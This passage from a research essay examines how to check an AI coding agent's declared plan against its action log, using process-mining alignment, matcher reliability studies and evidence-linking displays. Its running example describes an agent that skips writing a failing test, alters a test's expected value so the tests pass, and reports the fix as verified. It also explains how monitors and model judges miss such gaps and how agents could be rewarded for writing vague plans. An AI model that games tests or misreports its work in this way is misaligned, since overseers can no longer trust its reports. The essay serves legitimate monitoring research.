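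The results would need to be reported separately for each kind of fault, because an average over all the faults could show no difference between two displays that miss different things. Readers would probably be better at noticing work that the agent planned but never did when they see declared groups, and better at noticing unplanned actions when they see inferred groups. Neither grouping has an obvious advantage when a well-named step contains a mistake.

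The experiment would also have to be larger than those so far. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, readers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. Researchers would need about 150 judgements of faulty runs under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the 5% significance level, even if they treat every judgement as independent. That would take nearly 40 readers, each judging four faulty runs under each version.

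Prepared runs can't show whether people would open the groups in their own work. To find out, researchers could adapt the approach of *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed experienced developers doing their own coding tasks with their usual agents and had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. Developers could use each grouping for a few weeks while researchers record which headings they open and which faults they find only later.

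## Checking one grouping against the other

An agent's own plan and the groups inferred from its log tend to be wrong in different places, so comparing them can expose errors that a reader would miss in either one. The hard part is deciding which actions carry out which step of the plan. People often disagree about this, and programs do no better.

### The procedure

The comparison has four stages:

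1. Infer groups from the actions and their results, without giving the grouper the plan, the commentary or the self-report.
2. Match each declared step to the actions that carry it out, using what the actions did and not when they happened.
3. Sort every step and action into one of the four results in the table below.
4. Show the reader the differences, with links to the log entries behind them.

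The order of the first two stages matters because a grouper that has read the plan may copy its labels. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a model's judgements by hand, they similarly hid the model's verdict until the coding was done.

Matching logged actions to plan steps by content also matters, because matching them by time would repeat any error in the agent's status marks and leave nothing to check those marks against.

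| Result | What the log shows | What a reader may need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Actions that carry out the step in the declared order, and any verification its tick implies | Whether the agent did the work well |
| Matched, but out of order or unverified | Actions that carry out the step, but at an unexpected point or with nothing that confirms the result | Whether the order mattered, or what would confirm the result |
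| Empty step | No action that carries out the step | Whether the agent skipped the step or the matcher missed it |
| Unplanned action | An action that carries out no declared step | Whether the action changes what the result means |

A matcher that respects order can wrongly report steps as missing if it goes through the plan one step at a time and gives each step the earliest suitable action after the previous match. For example, if it wrongly accepts action 10 of the billing-export run, the altered test, as "Write a failing test", it will look for the parser fix after action 10, find none and report the fix as missing. The program that Oota and colleagues used to check plans avoids this by searching for the best in-order assignment of all the steps together, so one loose match can't displace better ones.

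### The example under a strict and a lenient matcher

A matcher also needs a standard for what counts as carrying out a step. The following table compares two standards on the billing-export run. For the step "Write a failing test", the strict matcher accepts only a new test, while the lenient one accepts any edit to a test.

| Declared step | Strict matcher | Lenient matcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the bug | Actions 1–3 | Actions 1–3 |
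| 2. Write a failing test | None | Action 10 |
| 3. Fix the parser | Actions 4 and 9 | Actions 4 and 9 |
| 4. Run the tests | Actions 5, 8 and 11 | Actions 5, 8 and 11 |
| No step | Actions 6, 7, 10 and 12 | Actions 6, 7 and 12 |

The strict matcher finds actions for 3 of the 4 steps and places 8 of the 12 actions. The lenient one also places the altered test under step 2, so it finds actions for all 4 steps and places 9 actions. With the lenient matcher, the reader can no longer see that the altered test was unplanned or that the agent skipped step 2.

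Checking order and verification would partly fix this. Step 2 comes before step 3 in the plan, but action 10 comes after both edits to the parser, so the lenient match belongs under "out of order". The step also calls for a *failing* test, and the only test run after action 10 passes, so the match is unverified too. However, programmers often write a test after a fix, so a reader may well dismiss a note about order.

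A reader can spot a bad match more easily when the display shows the inferred label beside the declared step. If "Change the test's expected value and re-run" appears beside "Write a failing test", the reader can see that the two differ, even though the matcher accepted one as the other.

### Alignment in process mining

Researchers had a formal method for this comparison before language-model agents existed. It comes from *process mining*, the study of how organisations' procedures run in practice, using the records their computer systems keep. The equivalent of a declared plan is a *process model*, which defines the permitted sequences of activities. *Conformance checking* compares the model with the recorded events. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, asked whether a company's log and its model conform to each other. *Conformance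 checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (2011) introduced a technique that reports which activities people skipped or inserted. Adriansyah's *Aligning observed and modeled behavior* (2014) is a doctoral thesis on this approach, called alignment, and *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) calls it the current state of the art.

An *alignment* pairs the events in a log with the activities in one complete sequence that the model permits. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, define three kinds of move and give each a standard cost:

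| Move | Meaning for an agent's run | Standard cost |
|---|---|---|
| In both log and model | An action carries out a step | 0 |
| In the log only | An unplanned action | 1 |
| In the model only | An empty step | 1 |

The standard scheme penalizes pairing an event with a different activity so heavily that no sensible alignment includes such a pair. The *optimal* alignment is the one with the lowest total penalty, and a program can find it with a shortest-path algorithm.

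In one example, a company handles reimbursement requests. The log records these steps for one request: register, examine thoroughly, check ticket, decide, pay. The model allows only this sequence: register, examine casually, check ticket, decide, reject. The closest alignment has four mismatches, because the thorough examination and the payment occur only in the log, and the casual examination and the rejection occur only in the model.

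The total cost gives a *fitness* score between 0 and 1:

Fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment / cost if nothing matched)

If nothing matched, all five events and all five activities would cost 1 each, so the fitness here is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6.

The billing agent's plan can serve as the model, but somebody must first decide what the plan permits. This makes a large difference to the score, even with the strict matcher:

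| What the plan permits | Actions matched | Unplanned actions | Empty steps | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Several actions per step | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Several actions per step, and returns from testing to fixing | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.69 |

Only the last row treats the second edit to the parser (action 9) as part of "Fix the parser". People who write a four-step plan usually mean something like this, but the plan's text doesn't include these permissions.

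A program must also choose between alignments with the same cost. With one action per step, any of the first three actions could match "Find the bug", and four combinations of an edit and a later test run could match steps 3 and 4, so 12 alignments have a cost of 10. A display that shows only one of them will present arbitrary choices as findings.

The score can also be high when most cases deviate from the model. One of the models that van der Aalst and colleagues tested has a fitness of 0.8, although fewer than a third of the 1,391 recorded cases follow it from beginning to end. The score is high because most cases share several activities with the model. The list of mismatches is more useful than the score to someone reading an agent's run.

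### Costs that hide what they should reveal

Some mismatches matter more than others, so their penalties can vary. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment could carry a larger penalty than skipping a minor check, and that similar activities could match at a partial penalty. In their example, letting the thorough examination stand in for the casual one at a penalty of 0.8 would reduce the total from 4 to 2.8. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) also describes schemes with *milestones*, activities whose omission carries a very large penalty.

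Both ideas look attractive for agents. A designer might make "Write a failing test" a milestone, because an agent that skips it has less evidence for its fix, and might let edits to existing tests match the step at 0.8, because agents often extend a test file that already exists. Suppose the penalty for skipping the milestone is 10. In the billing run, using the most permissive version of the plan, the two best candidates are:

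- **Leave step 2 empty.** The skipped milestone costs 10 and the four unplanned actions cost 4, for a total of 14.
- **Use the altered test as step 2.** The partial match costs 0.8. The parser fix must now come after action 10, where there isn't one, so it counts as skipped and costs 1. Seven actions match nothing and cost 7. The total is 8.8.

The program would choose the second alignment. It would report that the agent wrote its failing test and never fixed the parser, when the reverse is closer to the truth. A large penalty for an empty step makes the program more likely to fill that step with something else. Aligning with standard penalties and weighing the mismatches by consequence afterwards is safer.

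*History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* argues more generally that people often set the costs by judgement, and that errors in them can lead to alignments that are not the most probable explanation of what happened. It proposes deriving the costs from past executions instead. A company that has processed thousands of reimbursements has such a history, but an agent writes a new plan for each task. A developer could still derive some general costs from past runs, for example from how often an agent commits its work after the tests pass.

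Another difficulty is that van der Aalst and colleagues assume that events and activities carry labels that connect them. *AgentLTL* (2026) makes the same assumption for language-model agents, treating each tool call as an event with a type, linked to the things it acts on. It compares a run that searches and reads files before answering with a run that gives the same answer without looking anything up. Tool types are enough to distinguish these runs, but not to decide whether an edit to a test carries out the plan step "Write a failing test", because the agent wrote that step in ordinary language. A person, a set of rules or a model has to decide which matches are possible before alignment can find the best overall arrangement.

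### Comparing boundaries

One can also compare the two groupings by where they divide the run, without matching any labels. In the billing run, binding by time puts boundaries after actions 3 and 4, and the finer inferred division puts them after actions 3, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

Both declared boundaries are also inferred, so precision is 2/2, or 1.0. Only two of the five inferred boundaries are declared, so recall is 2/5, or 0.4. F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.57.

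The two divisions don't conflict, despite the apparently poor agreement. Every inferred group fits inside one declared group, and the inferred division just splits "Run the tests" into four parts.

The coarser inferred division, with boundaries after actions 3 and 11, shares one boundary with the declared grouping, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Its group "Make the tests pass" covers actions 4 to 11, while the declared step "Run the tests" covers actions 5 to 12. These groups overlap, but neither contains the other, so they can't both be natural units of the same work. The scores of 0.57 and 0.5 hardly distinguish harmless extra detail from a real disagreement, so a program should report separately whether one grouping fits inside the other.

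The plan's headings can be wrong even when the inferred groups fit perfectly inside them. The four inferred groups inside "Run the tests" are an environment repair, a second fix, a change to a test and a commit, and none of these labels means the same as the heading. Comparing the boundaries is useful because it shows the reader which labels to compare.

### How reliably people and programs match steps to actions

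Oota and colleagues checked their program against two human annotators on 100 runs in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Each annotator independently decided whether a run had preserved its declared plan. They agreed on 71% of the runs, but their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with each annotator about as much as they agreed with each other.

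The low figures are more striking because household runs should be easy to match. In one published trace, the plan step is "Clean mug" and the agent's action is "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1". But other steps are ambiguous, such as "Look around and identify the location of a pillow". Readers might disagree about whether walking to the armchair counts as looking around.

The annotators judged whole runs, so these figures don't measure agreement on single steps. Agreement on steps could be higher, since a disagreement about one step can change the verdict on a run.

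A match doesn't show that the action worked. The program checks whether the agent attempted the steps in order, and the researchers evaluate success separately. In several traces the agent puts an object somewhere and then immediately moves it to the same place, apparently because the first command had no effect. A matcher that looked only at the wording would mark the step as done on the first attempt.

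Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a related problem when they matched claims in self-reports to actions. Their program handled the easy cases by rule. If a claim named a file or a command, for example, the program looked for that name in the log. Rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts, and a language model decided 52.8%. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
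|---|---|---|
| **By hand: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **By hand: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The kappa was 0.185, and most of the model's errors favoured the agent. It judged 67% of the claims supported, compared with 36% by hand. The hand coding agreed with 26 of the model's 33 rejections (79%) but only 29 of its 66 acceptances (44%). The sample deliberately covers each type of verdict, so these shares may not hold for all claims. But if a matcher has the same bias, a step it reports as empty is worth checking, while a full set of matched steps is only weak evidence that the agent carried out its plan.

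Adding a middle verdict didn't help. When the researchers also allowed "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial" and kappa was 0.106. If an interface could mark steps as "partly done", most steps might likewise get that label.

These results are far below the kappa of 0.99 that Liu and colleagues reported for sorting actions into four fixed phases of software repair. Their sample left out the most ambiguous actions, and the studies use different tasks and slightly different statistics, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. Fixed phases have definitions that a program can test, such as whether the agent edited application code, whereas each new plan has new steps that the agent does not define.

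An agent can make its plan easier to check by naming things that also occur in the log. "Add a test for day-month order to the date tests, and see it fail" is easier to check than "Write a failing test", because a program can look for an edit to that file followed by a failing run. The agent may not know these details at the start, so it could add them when it begins the step.

Promises *not* to do something are even easier to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no log entry touches the named file. If the billing agent's plan had included "Leave the existing tests unchanged", the program could have detected that action 10 contradicted it without judging the agent's purpose.

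### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if the errors it looks for are uncommon. The rates in this calculation are invented. Suppose the headings of 5% of groups misdescribe the actions under them. The checker flags 80% of these groups, and also flags 15% of the groups whose headings are sound. For 2,000 groups, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
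|---|---|---|---|
| Heading misdescribes the group | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Heading is sound | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 365 | 1,635 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 365 flags (22%) are right, so a reader who mostly finds nothing wrong in flagged groups may soon stop opening them.

The flags are still informative, because a flagged group is more than four times as likely as an average one to have a bad heading, and only 1.2% of unflagged groups have one. To make more of the flags correct, a developer should reduce false alarms first. If the checker caught every bad heading but still flagged 15% of the good ones, 26% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 80% of the bad headings but flagged just 5% of the good ones, 46% would be correct.

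The share of flags that are right also depends on how common bad headings are. If 20% of headings were wrong and the checker performed as in the table, 57% of its flags would be right. Comparing the two groupings is therefore more useful on long runs, where plans go wrong more often.

### When both groupings are wrong

The two groupings can agree and both be wrong. This happens more often if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent's labels are wrong 10% of the time and the inferred labels 20% of the time. The table compares independent errors with a case in which the second model repeats half of the agent's errors and gets the other half right.

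| Out of 100 labels | Independent errors | Half of the agent's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Only the agent wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Only the second model wrong | 18 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |

The second model is equally accurate in both columns, but comparing its labels with the agent's exposes eight of the agent's ten errors in the first column and five in the second. If a reader trusts every label on which the two agree, at most 2.7% of the trusted labels are wrong in the first column and 6.3% in the second. The second model's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge it as a checker.

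Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how much two copies of one model differ. They had a planner, which set sub-goals, and an actor, which carried them out, describe the same moment in a grid-based game. Each filled in a form with fixed fields without seeing the other's answers, and a program compared the forms. The planner and actor contradicted each other in 26.5% of comparisons when both were Claude Opus 5 and in 41.6% when both were GPT-5.6-sol. The Opus 5 rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than when the researchers repeatedly sampled the same role, so random variation doesn't explain it.

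A copy of the agent's own model can therefore disagree with it, but those figures come from screenshots. When the same game positions were given as structured text, disagreement fell to 9.6% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6-sol. An action log is also text, so two copies of a model may read it in nearly the same way, even if that reading is wrong. Using another developer's model to group the actions seems safer, though that model may have learned similar habits from similar data.

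The study also shows that an actor can follow a plan while misunderstanding the state of the game. Among the runs in which a judge found that the actor had pursued every sub-goal, 82.9% contained at least one contradiction about that state. A step-by-step match would have found nothing wrong in these runs. Comparing answers to fixed questions, such as "Did the agent change any existing test?", may expose disagreements that comparing headings would miss.

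### Vague steps and safe plans

A step can be so vague that almost any action matches it. "Work on the date problem" covers every action in the billing run except perhaps the commit. A plan made of such steps would have no empty steps and hardly any unplanned actions.

Process-mining researchers treat this as a separate fault, which they call *underfitting*. One model that van der Aalst and colleagues discuss can replay all the recorded reimbursement cases, so its fitness is a perfect 1. But it would also accept a case in which someone registered a request, made the decision five times and then rejected the request. They say this model lacks *precision*, because a precise model excludes most of what didn't happen. This is different from the precision of a set of boundaries.

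A developer can test a plan in a similar way, by matching it against the logs of other tasks. If the billing agent's plan matches the log of an unrelated repair about as well as it matches the log of its own run, the developer learns little about this run from a good match. The logs must come from similar work, since almost any repair plan will fail to match the log of a travel booking.

Vague plans become a bigger problem if developers reward agents for agreement between plan and log. An agent could raise its score by doing what it announced, by updating its plan when it changes course, or, most easily, by announcing less. Training could then produce plans too vague to conflict with the log, and readers would lose the specific steps that make a declared grouping useful. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

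Li and colleagues fine-tune models on stretches of interaction, from both failed and successful runs, in which planner and actor gave matching descriptions of the game. The resulting agents outperformed those trained by other methods. But these agents had to choose one of a few fixed answers for every field, which leaves less room for vagueness than a plan in free prose. A reward for agreement would be safer if it also penalised plans that fit unrelated logs. Using agreement only to monitor agents, not to train them, would avoid the incentive to write vague plans.

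### Three combined displays

An interface that has both groupings can use the declared steps as headings and put the inferred groups inside them, or it can list the inferred groups in order and show the matching steps beside them. The table shows where each part of the billing run would appear.

| Inferred group | Declared heading above it, bound by time | Declared steps beside it, matched by content |
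|---|---|---|
| Locate the bug (1–3) | Find the bug | Find the bug |
| First fix (4) | Fix the parser | Fix the parser |
| Repair the environment (5–7) | Run the tests | Run the tests (5); no step (6–7) |
| Second fix (8–9) | Run the tests | Run the tests (8); Fix the parser (9) |
| Change the test's expected value and re-run (10–11) | Run the tests | No step (10); Run the tests (11) |
| Commit (12) | Run the tests | No step |

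When the plan's steps form the outer level, the reader sees four familiar headings, and the empty step stays in the list. This suits someone who approved the plan and wants to know how far the agent has got. However, the altered test stays hidden under "Run the tests" unless the interface opens that heading, for example because the inferred labels inside don't match it. The layout also requires every inferred group to fit inside one step. Where groups overlap, the program has to split one of them, and should show that it did.

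When the inferred groups are the outer level, the change to the test has its own heading, and "no step" beside it shows that the agent didn't announce the change. This layout suits someone deciding whether to accept the finished work. A declared step without actions has no natural place in the list, so the interface needs a separate line for such steps. The reader also sees any errors by the second model first.

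A third design keeps the plan and links each tick to the action that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend this for claims about outcomes, and suggest marking any claim that no action in the log verifies. In the billing run, "Write a failing test" would have no link, and "Fix the parser" would link to action 11, the passing test run. That second link would be misleading unless the interface also showed the change to the test just before it.

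The designs can be combined, but adding elements doesn't guarantee better review. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added links and ticks to a trace with declared headings, participants became more confident in wrong answers without catching more of them. A link may persuade a reader just by being there. Showing where links are missing may be more useful, because each gap gives the reader something specific to check.

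### Systems that link claims to evidence

Several recent systems build links of this kind. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that runs beside an unmodified coding agent and turns its session into a graph. They tested it with Codex. The graph has three layers:

- **Trace records** are messages, actions and results that a program copies from the session by fixed rules. Where it meets missing or unfamiliar entries, it records the gap.
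- **Evidence nodes** each hold one unit of work, such as a command with its output, or an object such as a changed file or a plot.
- **Workflow nodes** group the evidence into phases: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim.

Links between the nodes have types, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can start from the agent's final claim, follow the links back to the files and commands behind it, and open the original records.

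In one of the two examples, Codex added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points, patched its own function, added a test for that case and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run. The graph showed the two stages separately, so a reader could see which behaviour each run had tested.

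LEDGER is closest to an inferred grouping with the plan beside it, since the agent's plan is one node among others and doesn't supply the headings. Fixed rules produce the trace records, but a model groups them and chooses which links to draw. Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The model also reads the agent's messages, so a "supports" link could rest partly on the agent's own explanation. The dashboard shows the model's calls and errors so that a reader can check whether an apparent gap comes from the agent or the graph. The researchers didn't test LEDGER with users.

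Links to objects could help with the billing run where links to actions alone would not. Action 10 changed the test file, and action 11, the passing run, used it. A reader could follow the tick beside "Fix the parser" to the passing run, then to the test file, and then to the edit to the expected value. This would work only if the graph linked the test file to both actions and the reader followed those links.

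*HANSEL* (2026) describes a system that picks out the pages that contributed to a web-browsing agent's answer and shows them as live pages in the state the agent saw. The selection scored an F1 of 0.831 and cut the material by 54.3%. In a study, 14 participants verified answers more efficiently with it. The system helps readers check whether the evidence supports the answer. But a purchase or a changed setting may contribute nothing to the answer, so a reader would still need a list of unplanned actions to find it.

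Linking claims to tool results after the run depends on the same uncertain matching as comparing the plan with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite one system, TRACER, that avoids this by recording which tool result supports a claim when the agent makes the claim. This record is similar to binding by tag. No second model is needed to infer the link, but where the agent supplies it, a program still has to check that the result contains what the agent claims.
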